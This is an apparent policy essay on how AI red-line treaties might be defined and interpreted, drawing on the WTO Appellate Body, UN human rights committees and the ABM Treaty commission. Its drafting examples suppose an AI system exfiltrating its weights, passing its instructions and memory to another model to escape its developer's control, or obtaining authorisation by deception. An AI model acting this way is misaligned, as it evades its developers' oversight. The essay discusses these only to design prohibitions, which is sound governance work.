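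Field and colleagues' sample is small and was not chosen at random. Their abstract describes participants as split, but their conclusion describes them as sceptical, so the balance of opinion is somewhat unclear. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response when crossed, which is looser than a prohibition. Self-replication is easier to define than research automation, but Finke doubts that anyone has yet specified capabilities like it well enough to withstand deliberate evasion.

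### The example clause in full

Here is one way to specify the ban on self-replication in advance. The percentages and time limits are invented:

> 1. A developer must not let its AI system replicate itself without explicit human authorisation.
> 2. A system replicates itself if its actions cause any of the following outside the servers that the developer has registered for it: (a) the storage of more than 1% of its weights, in any format; (b) the start of another instance of the system; (c) the training of a model that scores at least 80% as high as the system on the tests in Annex A.
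> 3. Authorisation is explicit if an employee named in the register approved that act of replication in writing during the previous 24 hours, after receiving a notice of its destination and purpose. Approval that the system obtained by deception does not count.
> 4. An attempt counts as replication even if a safeguard stops it.
> 5. The developer is in breach however careful it was.
> 6. Changes to the percentages or to Annex A take effect after 90 days unless a third of the parties object.

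This version settles most of the questions the short clause left open. Extra instances on the developer's registered servers are not replication. A standing permission in a forgotten configuration file is too old to count, and approval of a two-hundred-step plan counts only if the notice mentioned the copying. The duty falls on a company, which a court can fine. A developer could check most of this in its own logs.

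The definition still gets some cases wrong. Suppose a developer tests before release whether its system will try to escape. It puts the system in a sealed environment with an apparent route to the internet, and the system tries to send its weights to an outside address. The environment blocks the transfer, and nobody is in danger. Under paragraph 4, the developer is in breach for running the kind of experiment that IDAIS wants developers to run. Its lawyers would probably advise it to stop testing. The negotiators could exempt tests, but they would then have to define a test tightly enough that a company could not pass off a real escape attempt as one.

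The definition also misses a case that most people would want it to cover. Suppose a system rents a server, installs another company's freely available model on it, and passes its instructions, passwords and stored memory to that model. The new system carries on the old one's work where the developer can't reach it. But the old system hasn't moved its weights, started a new instance of itself or trained a model, so paragraph 2 doesn't apply. A tribunal applying only the original one-sentence clause could decide that this was replication. The negotiators could also ban passing instructions and memory to another model, but that ban would cover AI systems that do this to hand off part of an ordinary task.

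## How the WTO Appellate Body built precedent and lost its judges

A tribunal could read the one-sentence clause to cover the system that hands its instructions and memory to another company's model, but the next tribunal would be free to read it differently. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members agree on rules for international trade, largely solved this problem with a court called the Appellate Body. From 1996 the Appellate Body built up a consistent reading of trade law that governments and lower panels relied on. The United States then blocked the replacement of judges whose terms had ended, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

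### From complaint to binding ruling

A trade dispute goes through these steps:

1. The complaining state asks the other state for talks. Brazil and the United States held theirs on 25 September 2026, over new American duties on Brazilian goods.
2. If the talks fail, the complaining state asks the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit, for a panel of independent experts. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States objected to Brazil's request on 24 November. An objection only delays the case, because when Brazil asks again the members must set up the panel unless they all agree not to.
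3. The panel establishes the facts, interprets the treaty, shows both states a draft and publishes its report.
4. Either state may appeal on points of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear the appeal, and they have 90 days to uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions.
5. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts the final report unless every member, including the winner, wants to reject it. Trade lawyers call this negative consensus, and it makes adoption nearly automatic.

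The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that came before the WTO, had dispute panels but no appeals, and a losing state could veto the report against it. When governments gave up that veto, they added the Appellate Body as a check on bad panel reports. They expected few appeals, but the losing or dissatisfied side appealed about 70% of panel decisions, according to *The Rule of Precedent and the Role of the Appellate Body* (Bacchus and Lester, 2020). James Bacchus is a former chairman of the Appellate Body and Simon Lester is a trade lawyer, so their account is friendly to it.

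Under Article 3.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the treaty that governs the procedure, the system must provide "security and predictability" to world trade, but its rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the treaties. Judges can easily meet both requirements when the text is clear. If it is vague, they have to choose a reading to give states predictability, and a state that preferred another reading will feel that it has a new obligation. GATT panels had ruled inconsistently, for example on which foreign and domestic products were similar enough that a government had to tax them equally.

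### How expectation became presumption

The Appellate Body first addressed the weight of earlier reports in *Japan – Alcohol* (1996). It said that adopted panel reports bind only the parties to the dispute, but that they create "legitimate expectations" among members, so later panels should take them into account where relevant. In *US – Shrimp* (2001), it applied the same approach to its own reports. A panel checking whether the United States had complied with an earlier ruling had relied on the Appellate Body's reasoning in that ruling. The Appellate Body said that it would have expected the panel to do so, and that it had meant its reasoning to guide future panels too.

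Both of those panels could still treat earlier reasoning as advice. In *US – Oil Country Tubular Goods* (2004), a dispute about American duties on Argentine steel pipe, the judges went further, saying that following their earlier conclusions was "what would be expected from panels", especially on identical issues. In *US – Stainless Steel (Mexico)* (2008), they turned that expectation into a test, holding that security and predictability imply that, "absent cogent reasons", the same legal question will get the same answer in a later case.

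The phrase "cogent reasons" does not appear in the WTO treaties. Lester found in *The Origins of the "Cogent Reasons" Approach* (2019) that the European Communities, as the EU then called itself at the WTO, introduced it in a submission to the *Stainless Steel* panel. They argued that a panel's mere disagreement with the Appellate Body was not a cogent reason. The United States also used the phrase, saying it had given the panel cogent reasons why earlier rulings were seriously flawed. The Appellate Body adopted the phrase without defining it.

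### Zeroing

The earlier rulings concerned dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. The importing country may charge an extra duty up to the margin of dumping, which is the average shortfall as a percentage of the export price. In a hypothetical example, a Canadian mill sells timber at home for $100 a load and ships four loads to American buyers.

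| Load | Export price | Shortfall, counting every sale | Shortfall with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | $95 | $5 | $5 |
| 3 | $105 | −$5 | $0 |
| 4 | $110 | −$10 | $0 |
| Total | $400 | $0 | $15 |
| Margin of dumping | | 0% | 3.75% |

Zeroing counts the shortfall on every sale above the normal value as zero. Without zeroing, the mill has not dumped and the United States may not charge an extra duty, but with it the same four sales justify a duty of 3.75%. Critics say zeroing inflates duties. Its defenders, above all the United States, reply that loads 1 and 2 did undercut American mills, and that the higher price of load 4 does not help the mills that lost those sales.

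The treaties do not explicitly mention zeroing. The Appellate Body reasoned that dumping describes how an exporter prices a product overall, so an authority must count all the exporter's sales, and it ruled against zeroing in every appeal it heard. The panel in *Stainless Steel* was the second in a short time to refuse to follow the Appellate Body on this point, saying that it had "no option but to respectfully disagree". The Appellate Body reversed the panel's conclusions.

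The United States had an unusually good legal argument on zeroing. The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's reading if it is one of several the text permits. The Appellate Body held that the text permitted only one reading on zeroing, which is hard to reconcile with two panels of trade experts having read it the other way. Lester noted in *United States—Final Anti-Dumping Measures on Stainless Steel from Mexico* (2008) that some scholars considered the zeroing rulings an overreach, though nearly all WTO members that had expressed a view opposed zeroing in most situations.

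### The softwood lumber panel

In April 2019, a panel hearing a Canadian complaint about American duties on softwood lumber again departed from the Appellate Body. The complaint concerned "targeted" dumping, where an exporter hides low prices in one place behind high prices in another. In the example, loads 1 and 2 might have gone to Texas and loads 3 and 4 to Oregon. The Anti-Dumping Agreement lets an authority in such cases compare the average normal value with the price of each export sale, instead of comparing two averages.

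The panel pointed out that without zeroing, this special method usually gives the same result as comparing averages. The average export price in the example is $100, so comparing averages gives a margin of 0%. Comparing each load with $100 and adding up the results also gives 0%, unless loads 3 and 4 count as zero. The panel refused to read the treaty in a way that made one of its provisions useless, and allowed zeroing in these cases. Mexico had answered this argument in 2008, saying that the two methods match only if both use the same normal value, while American officials used monthly averages for one and much longer averages for the other.

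*United States—Anti-Dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber from Canada* (Ridi, 2020) describes how carefully the panel presented its disobedience. The panel followed the Appellate Body on another question, on which Canada won. It also kept the phrase "cogent reasons" in its report after the United States asked it to remove the phrase. But it never explained which of its reasons were cogent or why. Ridi thinks the test must require more than a belief that the earlier ruling was wrong, since otherwise an earlier ruling would carry no extra weight.

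A 2014 panel had tried to say what that something might be. It thought that a later panel could depart from an Appellate Body interpretation if:

- the members had since adopted a different interpretation by vote;
- the interpretation had proved unworkable in some circumstances;
- it put WTO rules in conflict with each other;
- it rested on a factual mistake.

That panel found that none of these applied in its case. Canada appealed the lumber ruling, but the Appellate Body lost its quorum before it could hear the appeal, so nobody knows whether its judges would have accepted the panel's reasons.

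### The American case against precedent

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set out the American objections in *U.S. Statements at the December 18, 2018, DSB Meeting* (2018) and the longer *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its main legal argument was that the WTO's founding agreement gives the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, where all members can take part in decisions, "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations. A dispute may involve only a few members, and its outcome becomes final unless every member objects. USTR argued that if such a ruling also controls later cases, a few states and three judges have in effect interpreted the treaty for everybody.

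The United States also objected on practical grounds that precedent locks in errors, because it assumes that the judges found the best interpretation the first time they considered a question. A panel that must defer will not examine the text for itself, it argued, so a better reading is less likely to emerge. The United States was willing to let panels cite earlier reports that they found persuasive. It also pointed out that the 2008 passage on cogent reasons was not needed to decide the case, because the judges had declined to rule on Mexico's claim that the panel had breached its duties by refusing to follow earlier rulings.

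By 2020 the argument had become a constitutional one. USTR wrote that the United States could not legitimately submit to a rule imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the agreement of the country or its Congress.

Bacchus and Lester replied that the Appellate Body had never claimed to bind anyone beyond the parties. Since a losing party can appeal, a panel that departs from earlier rulings will naturally try to explain why, and they saw little difference between requiring cogent reasons and asking whether the earlier reasoning is persuasive. The lumber panel had used the cogent-reasons test to depart from precedent, which suggested that the test did not force panels to follow earlier rulings. Bacchus and Lester also noted that the United States, like every other member, cites favourable earlier rulings in its own cases.

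They acknowledged one possible difference, raised by the Canadian trade official Robert McDougall. Under the American standard, a panel follows an earlier ruling if it finds a reason to, whereas under the cogent reasons test it follows the ruling unless it finds a reason not to. Where the burden lies matters most on close questions such as zeroing, on which panels and the Appellate Body disagreed.

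Bacchus and Lester are right about what the judges wrote, but the United States was closer to the truth about what happened in practice. Bacchus and Lester cite no case in which the Appellate Body overruled one of its earlier rulings. They suggest that it may have been reluctant to do so, or may have seen no compelling reason. In *Stainless Steel*, the Appellate Body reversed the panel for misreading the anti-dumping rules, not for departing from its earlier rulings, but it also said that it was "deeply concerned" about that departure. The lumber panel's departure stood, but only because there was soon no Appellate Body to correct it.

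### How much each complaint explains

Besides objecting to the Appellate Body's use of precedent, the United States complained in 2018 that judges stayed on to finish cases after their terms had expired, missed the 90-day deadline, reviewed findings of fact, and gave advisory opinions on questions the dispute did not raise. The 2020 report also attacked the substance of particular rulings.

Missed deadlines explain little of the American opposition to the Appellate Body. USTR says the body generally met its deadline until 2011, yet the United States said in 2018 that it had been warning about overreach for more than fifteen years. The complaint about fact-finding is more serious, because the facts under review included the meaning of American law. But members could have solved either problem with a clearer rule on deadlines or on the scope of appeals, without changing the rest of the system.

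The substance of the rulings probably explains most of the anger. Five of the six interpretations that the 2020 report attacks, including the one on zeroing, limit the extra duties a state can charge on dumped, subsidised or suddenly increasing imports. Bacchus and Lester call this the true American concern, and think the United States had long hoped that new judges would overrule the old ones on these points.

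Precedent made each of these defeats last, because losing one appeal meant losing the next ones too. Without precedent, the United States could have defended zeroing afresh in every dispute, and would sometimes have won, as it did before the *Stainless Steel* and softwood lumber panels. Complaints about precedent are therefore hard to separate from complaints about substance, since a government has little reason to object to a precedent it likes.

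During the 2019 negotiations, David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a compromise stating that "Precedent is not created" by WTO disputes, and that panels should take earlier reports into account to the extent that they find them relevant. This was close to what the United States had asked for, but it still refused. Bacchus and Lester see the refusal as a sign that the United States wanted different results. Another possible explanation is that the United States did not trust the judges to follow a new rule, since it had said in 2018 that members needed to discuss why the judges had felt free to depart from clear rules. On either explanation, better wording on precedent would not have been enough to save the Appellate Body.

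### Appeals into the void

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so one member can block every appointment. As judges' terms ended, the United States withheld its consent. The terms of two of the last three judges expired on 10 December 2019, leaving the body unable to hear appeals, which require three judges.

Most of the damage came from states keeping the right to appeal after the Appellate Body lost its judges. A panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can now appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", and it gives the loser something close to the veto it had under the GATT. *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that the WTO's director of legal affairs had counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, including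 four in the past year.

Colombia regularly proposes, on behalf of a large group of members, that the WTO start selecting new judges. The United States blocked the proposal for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026). It blocked the 102nd attempt in November, when the group had grown to 132 members. The United States said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, and that the Appellate Body should not operate fully while talks on reform continue. Those talks have reached the stage of information sessions. Sumana and Van den Bossche, in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025), expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to function for years.

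Some members have built a substitute for the Appellate Body. WTO rules let two states settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree, and in 2020 a group of members agreed in advance to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. *Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists sixteen founders, including Brazil, China and the EU. By March 2026 the arrangement covered 61 WTO members, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. That figure counts the EU and its 27 member states separately, while the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) names 34 signatories, which do not include the United States.

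The arrangement had resolved only two appeals by then. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, said that its real success lay in its members' promise not to appeal into the void. That is plausible, but success is hard to measure when it consists of appeals that never happen. The wider system also still handles disputes. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new disputes, let five panel reports stand without an appeal, and settled eight disputes themselves. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system isn't functioning. The EU (2026) was more pessimistic in July, saying that the WTO has not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019.

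### A red-line tribunal on the same model

Suppose states adopt the self-replication clause and copy the WTO's procedure. In an early case, the appeal judges hold that a system replicates itself if it trains a smaller model on its own outputs. Later panels follow the ruling, so developers everywhere know that the clause covers this practice. But State C took no part in the case, and its companies let their systems do this every day. State C now loses every dispute over the practice, much as the United States did over zeroing, and so has a reason to block the replacement of the next judge who retires.

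The Appellate Body was consistent because a small permanent bench heard every appeal and gave written reasons, and the losing state could not veto the adoption of its rulings. A new tribunal could copy these features. The Appellate Body's weakness was that member states had to agree unanimously on its judges. A red-line treaty could instead let a large majority appoint judges, or keep judges in office until their replacements are appointed. States that will agree only to a court they can disable would probably refuse to sign, but at least the negotiators would learn this before anyone relied on the court.

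Legislative override lets the parties to a treaty vote to replace a ruling they dislike, and WTO members already have this power. Three quarters of them, or 125 of the 166, can adopt a binding interpretation of the treaties, but they have never voted on one. The 132 members behind Colombia's proposal could, on paper, outvote the United States on what the treaties mean, although they can't appoint a judge over its objection. An override by majority also protects only the majority, so it would not have helped the United States on zeroing, where most members liked the rulings. Negotiators could protect an outvoted state by letting it opt out of a new interpretation, but for a ban on self-replication that would leave a gap exactly where the disputed conduct takes place.

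Rules on departing from precedent look more promising for AI than they were for trade. In 2019, Japan and Australia proposed that members confirm that panels may depart from Appellate Body interpretations. Bacchus and Lester would add a sentence to Article 3.2 giving panel and Appellate Body interpretations "persuasive value" but less authority than those adopted by the members. The most useful model for AI may be the 2014 panel's list of reasons for departing from a ruling, especially the last, that the ruling rested on a factual mistake. A tribunal might hold that training a smaller model is not replication because such models are far weaker than their originals. If developers later closed the gap, a panel could depart from the ruling because its premise was no longer true, without accusing the earlier judges of misreading the treaty. This would work only if judges stated the technical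 facts on which each ruling depends.

Time limits on appeals need a consequence for missing them. The WTO's 90-day limit had none, so the judges overran it and gave the United States a grievance. An AI treaty could make the panel's report final if the appeal judges miss their deadline. That would be a harsh rule for trade, but a developer waiting to learn whether its product is legal may prefer a hasty answer to no answer.

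### Whether trade experience applies to security

Most AI red lines concern security, where states are least willing to accept outside judgment. WTO law contains an exception for action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review the use of this exception. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. When panels ruled in December 2022 that it did not justify American steel and aluminium tariffs, the United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges left to hear the case. If a self-replication treaty contained the same exception, a government could invoke it for almost any military or intelligence system, leaving the tribunal only civilian cases.

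An AI tribunal would probably also hear fewer cases than the WTO. The Brazilian complaint is number 646 in the WTO's list of disputes, and most trade measures are published laws that foreign exporters notice at once. Breaches of an AI red line should be rare, and developers or intelligence agencies could hide many of them. A tribunal that heard one case every few years would take decades to build a body of rulings like the Appellate Body's, and by then its early rulings would describe systems that nobody used any more.

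States would also have less to gain from keeping an AI tribunal alive. The United States has brought 124 complaints at the WTO, more than any other member, yet it disabled the Appellate Body and lost a useful tool. Under an AI treaty, the few countries with leading developers would mostly be defendants. They would still benefit if the tribunal restrained their rivals, and for a danger like uncontrolled self-replication that benefit might be large. But it depends on rivals obeying, which a government can't count on the way it can count on winning trade cases.

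A tribunal on AI red lines could win some trust by ruling first on safer questions, before it had to decide one on which a powerful state stood alone. For example, developers in many countries start extra instances of a model on their own servers, and a ruling that this is not replication would help them all. Zeroing was a riskier question for the WTO. When Lester wrote about it in 2008, all the recent complaints were against the United States, so the same country lost each ruling.

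## How human rights committees interpret treaties through general comments

The committees that supervise the UN's human rights treaties can publish a general comment interpreting a treaty whenever they think states need one, while a court has to wait for a case. A committee with this power over AI red lines could explain what "replicate" means before any system had replicated.

### What the committees do

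There are ten of these committees, according to the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). The best known is the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. The parties elect its 18 members, who serve four-year terms as individuals and don't take instructions from their governments. The members work part-time, and most are lawyers.

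Each party reports to the Committee every few years on how it is carrying out the treaty. Committee members question the state's delegation and publish their criticisms. Individuals can also complain to the Committee about states that have accepted this procedure, and the Committee then publishes its view on whether the state broke the treaty. Neither kind of finding is enforceable.

General comments draw on this work and then guide it. In 1997 Zambian police shot and wounded Rodger Chongwe, an opposition politician. The Human Rights Committee found that Zambia had violated his right to life even though he survived. The Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), adopted in 2018, generalizes this finding, stating that a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. Other survivors can now cite that statement in their complaints, and Committee members can use it to question any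 government about nonfatal shootings.

### Drafting General Comment 36

The Covenant provides that no one shall be "arbitrarily" deprived of life. The Committee's explanation of this right runs to 70 paragraphs and took more than three years to write:

1. The Committee held a half-day public discussion in July 2015.
2. Members went through a draft paragraph by paragraph. UN Geneva (2018) dates the end of this first reading to July 2017.
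3. States, UN agencies, campaign groups and academics sent in comments.
4. Members began a second reading in October 2017 and adopted the text a year later.

The Committee still works this way. It finished the first reading of General Comment 38, on freedom of association, in March 2026, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre (2026) reported a 30 June deadline for comments.

Yuval Shany, the member in charge of the draft, went through the comments in public meetings, and some of the comments led to changes in the text. The United Kingdom objected to making states "directly responsible" for the conduct of private security companies, so he took out "directly". Several states said that they could not disclose every targeting decision in a large war. According to the Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018), members agreed to say that states should "in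 general" disclose their criteria. But when Canada and the United States asked the Committee to delete a paragraph on wars of aggression, it kept an amended version.

The finished comment makes some vague phrases more precise. The Covenant allows countries that still have the death penalty to use it only for "the most serious crimes". The Committee limits the phrase to intentional killing, and lists attempted murder, armed robbery and drug offences among the crimes that can never qualify. Iran, a party to the Covenant, still executes people for drug offences.

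### Autonomous weapons

The Committee also tried to address a technology on which it had no cases. In July 2016, members could not agree on a sentence about new weapons and put it in square brackets to mark it as unsettled, according to the Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016). Shany mentioned that, the week before, Dallas police had used a robot to deliver the bomb that killed a gunman.

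The Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) covers the main debate, held that April. Some states argued that weapons were a matter for the law of armed conflict. Other commenters wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. Shany opposed a ban because machines, though they lack human compassion, also lack the fear and hatred that sometimes lead people to commit war crimes. Another member, Olivier de Frouville, thought that a weapon operating without any significant human intervention could never comply with the right to life, and that the comment should not imply otherwise. The members dropped the word "fully", which also made the paragraph cover more systems.

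They also disagreed about whether to give any instruction at all. De Frouville wanted the comment only to point out the legal and ethical problems, because the Committee had no experience with the subject. Christof Heyns objected that this would leave the issue "up in the air". He wanted a text that would stay relevant for 10 or 20 years. The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, was also reluctant to include an instruction, because general comments were supposed to codify what the Committee had already decided.

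The Committee kept the instruction. Under the published wording, states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, unless it has been established that their use would comply with the right to life and other international law. Shany's wording at the end of the April debate joined the two verbs with "or" instead of "and". A government could argue from the published wording that it may develop such a weapon as long as it doesn't deploy it, though the Committee may not have intended this.

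The paragraph puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, much as the scientists in Beijing wanted to put it on AI developers. But the Committee did not define an autonomous weapon or specify who must establish that its use is lawful, or how.

A year later the Committee took a firmer position on a narrower question, the use of autonomous weapons at peaceful assemblies. At a meeting on General Comment 37, members agreed that the text must prohibit this even though no such weapons were available yet, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019). Under the version they adopted in 2020, fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force must never be used to police an assembly. This red line was probably easier to draw because few governments would defend using such weapons against demonstrators.

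### Profiling by software

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) supervises a 1965 treaty that does not mention racial profiling. CERD defined the term in *General recommendation No. 36* (2020), "general recommendation" being its name for a general comment. It took the definition from a 2001 UN conference in Durban, under which police commit racial profiling if they rely on race "to any degree" in deciding whom to investigate.

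CERD could have chosen another definition, such as that of a European anti-racism commission, which covers only the use of race without "objective or reasonable justification". If police choose suspects using a crime-prediction program that gives race a small weight, CERD's definition covers this no matter how accurate the program is, while under the European one the police could try to justify it. Neither definition makes clear whether a program relies on race if it uses postcodes that closely track race.

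CERD addressed only AI in law enforcement. Amnesty International's *New CERD General recommendation No. 36 on Preventing and Combating Racial profiling* lists CERD's main demands, which include human rights assessments before and during the use of profiling systems, public disclosure of how the systems work, and independent oversight. The Committee on the Rights of the Child went further on one use of AI in 2021, when it called on states in General Comment 25 to prohibit by law the profiling of children for commercial purposes.

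Committees have made less use of this power since then. In November 2025, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted a general comment on the environment that omits AI. *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (Surasky, 2025) calls this an unacceptable gap. The committee's next subject is armed conflict. Its invitation to comment, reproduced in NORRAG's *Call for inputs* (2026), promises a second round of consultation, on the draft, only if resources allow. As of December 2026, no committee appears to have published a general comment devoted to AI.

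### How much weight courts give to committees

The International Court of Justice first explained how it treats these interpretations in 2010, in Guinea's case against the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congo had detained and expelled Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman who had lived there for 32 years. The Covenant allows a state to expel a lawful resident only under a decision reached "in accordance with law". The Court held that this law must itself be compatible with the Covenant, and noted that the Human Rights Committee read the treaty the same way. It said it did not have to follow the Committee but should give its interpretation "great weight", partly to keep international law clear and consistent.

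In 2021 the Court declined to follow CERD. The United Arab Emirates had ordered Qatari citizens to leave in 2017, and Qatar claimed this was discrimination based on "national origin", which the 1965 treaty prohibits. CERD had taken the view that treating people differently because of their citizenship could breach the treaty. The Court interpreted the words for itself and decided, by eleven votes to six, that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. The Court seems willing to use a committee's interpretation to support a reading it already finds plausible, but not to depart from what it considers the plain meaning of the text.

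The Court returned to the question in May 2026, when it advised the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, on whether a 1948 convention protects the right to strike (International Court of Justice, 2026). The convention never mentions the word "strike" (Associated Press, 2026), but ILO committees had long read the right into it. The Court agreed with them by ten votes to four, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), and gave their interpretations "great weight" (Oxford Human Rights Hub, *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*). It did not decide who may strike or what limits are lawful. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* predicts that one of the ILO's committees will go on settling those details. Judge Iwasawa, who in 2018 had urged the Human Rights Committee to be cautious,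 read out the opinion as the Court's president.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) address the same question from the states' side. The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law. Under its Conclusion 13, a committee's statement may lead to an agreement among the parties about what their treaty means, and later interpreters must take that agreement into account. But interpreters may not presume that a silent state accepts the committee's reading. If 20 states change their laws to match a general comment and 150 do nothing, the parties have not reached an agreement.

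### The objection that committees make law

The most serious dispute over these powers began in 1994 with General Comment 24, which dealt with reservations, the statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change some of its obligations. For example, when the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before the age of 18, which the Covenant forbids. The Committee claimed the power to decide whether a reservation was compatible with the treaty's purpose. It said that a state whose reservation was incompatible would normally remain bound by the whole treaty.

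The United States replied that the Covenant gave the Committee no power to issue binding interpretations. It also said that its reservations were part of its consent, so striking one out might cancel its ratification. The United Kingdom accepted that the Committee had to form a view on reservations to do its work, but denied that this view bound anyone. The United Kingdom and France argued that a state with an invalid reservation was not a party, because nobody could hold it to a treaty it had never agreed to.

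The Committee had already given its main defence in the comment itself. States rarely object to each other's reservations to human rights treaties, because one state loses little when another mistreats its own citizens, so somebody else has to assess them. The Committee also can't judge a report or a complaint without knowing which obligations apply. This is a good argument for letting the Committee form a view, a point Britain had largely conceded. It is a much weaker argument that a state can be bound by an obligation it expressly refused.

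Trinidad and Tobago tested this in 1998, when it withdrew from the complaints procedure and rejoined the same day with a reservation that barred complaints from prisoners on death row. In 1999 the Committee held the reservation invalid and agreed to consider a complaint from a death row prisoner. Trinidad and Tobago then left the procedure, so nobody can now use it to bring a complaint against the country. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed a compromise, under which a state that makes an invalid reservation is presumed to be bound without the reservation unless the state makes clear that it doesn't want to be.

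Much of General Comment 36 collects what the Human Rights Committee had already decided when reviewing reports and complaints, and many of its about 270 endnotes cite those findings. Defenders of general comments often say that this is all such comments do, but the paragraph on autonomous weapons goes beyond earlier decisions, as several members admitted during the debate. A committee on AI red lines would have the same problem with nearly everything it wrote before the first breach.

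### A general comment on the example clause

Suppose that a treaty contains the self-replication clause and sets up a committee of lawyers and engineers to supervise it. An invented general comment might run like this in outline:

> A system replicates itself if it creates, by any method, a system outside its developer's control that can carry on its work. Starting more instances on servers that the developer controls is not replication, because the developer can still stop them. Authorisation is explicit only if the person who gave it knew that the system would replicate itself, and where. Permission obtained by deception does not count. A state may be in breach even if a safeguard stops the attempt, but a supervised test in a sealed environment is not a breach. States must require developers to take reasonable precautions and must investigate every suspected case.

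This outline handles both cases that the full definition could not. Paragraph 4 permits the developer to test for escape attempts in a sealed environment. Under paragraph 2, the system that hands its instructions and memory to another company's model has replicated itself. But the outline is less exact, because someone has to judge whether a system is "able to carry on its work", while an engineer can measure what share of a model's weights has left a server.

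The committee could settle paragraph 1 before any breach had occurred. Nearly every government with an AI industry would welcome the paragraph, and if they wrote it into their own laws, their practice could establish agreement on the treaty's meaning. Paragraph 3 would probably also win wide support. The committee could then ask each state to say in its next report whether its developers still relied on old standing permissions.

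Paragraph 2 would be harder to establish. A state whose companies routinely train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and release them for anyone to run, might say that the committee had invented a new obligation. The committee could criticise the state's reports but could not make it change its laws, and a court might read "replicate" more narrowly. The committee would have no authority over a state that had not joined. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The United States has never accepted the Covenant's complaints procedure.

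General comments are also slow to produce and update. CERD took three years to go from first discussing profiling to publishing a text, and the comments that General Comment 36 replaced dated from 1982 and 1984. An AI committee could keep its general comment broad and issue short technical notes each year, but this would need more money and staff than the existing committees have.

Negotiators could strengthen such a committee by expressly authorising it in the treaty to interpret the red line before any case arises, which would answer part of the American objection of 1995. They could also reverse the International Law Commission's presumption about silence, so that a state accepts a general comment unless it objects within a year. This rule would mainly bind governments with no strong view, because a state with a strong interest in paragraph 2 would object in time.

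## How arms control commissions settle definitions after entry into force

Governments find it harder to reject an interpretation that their own delegates negotiated than one published by independent experts. Many arms control treaties therefore leave questions of application to an implementing body, which meets in private and usually works by consensus. When the parties agree on what a phrase means, they record it in an agreed statement without amending the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later interpreters must take that statement into account.

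### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles each side aimed at the other. If neither side could stop an attack, neither would need to build more missiles to get through. Defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles stayed legal. To keep them from becoming disguised ABM systems, Article VI forbade giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode".

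The treaty did not define that phrase. The United States published its own definition at signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. That definition would have covered, for example, any interceptor that flew too high to be aimed at aircraft. The Soviet Union had not agreed to it.

The treaty sent such questions to a Standing Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year. Neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. In the mid-1970s the United States complained that the Soviet Union had used an air defence radar to track strategic missiles in flight. The tracking soon stopped, and the two sides went on to negotiate a definition. They initialled the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* on 1 November 1978. It defines the phrase by what the equipment has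 done:

- An interceptor missile counts if an ABM radar guided it against a strategic missile, or if an ABM launcher fired it and an ABM radar guided it.
- A launcher counts if it fired an ABM interceptor.
- A radar counts if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, or if it tracked one alongside an ABM radar that was doing so.

An interceptor counts even if it misses its target, but a radar doesn't count merely because a strategic missile flew through its field of view while the radar was doing another job. The original complaint was about air defence radars taking measurements of strategic missiles, so the parties also promised not to use such radars this way at test ranges.

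The negotiators deliberately left open how the phrase would apply to interceptors that needed no radar. If either side built such interceptors, the parties would discuss the question and try to agree. They also promised to resolve doubts about individual radars in the commission.

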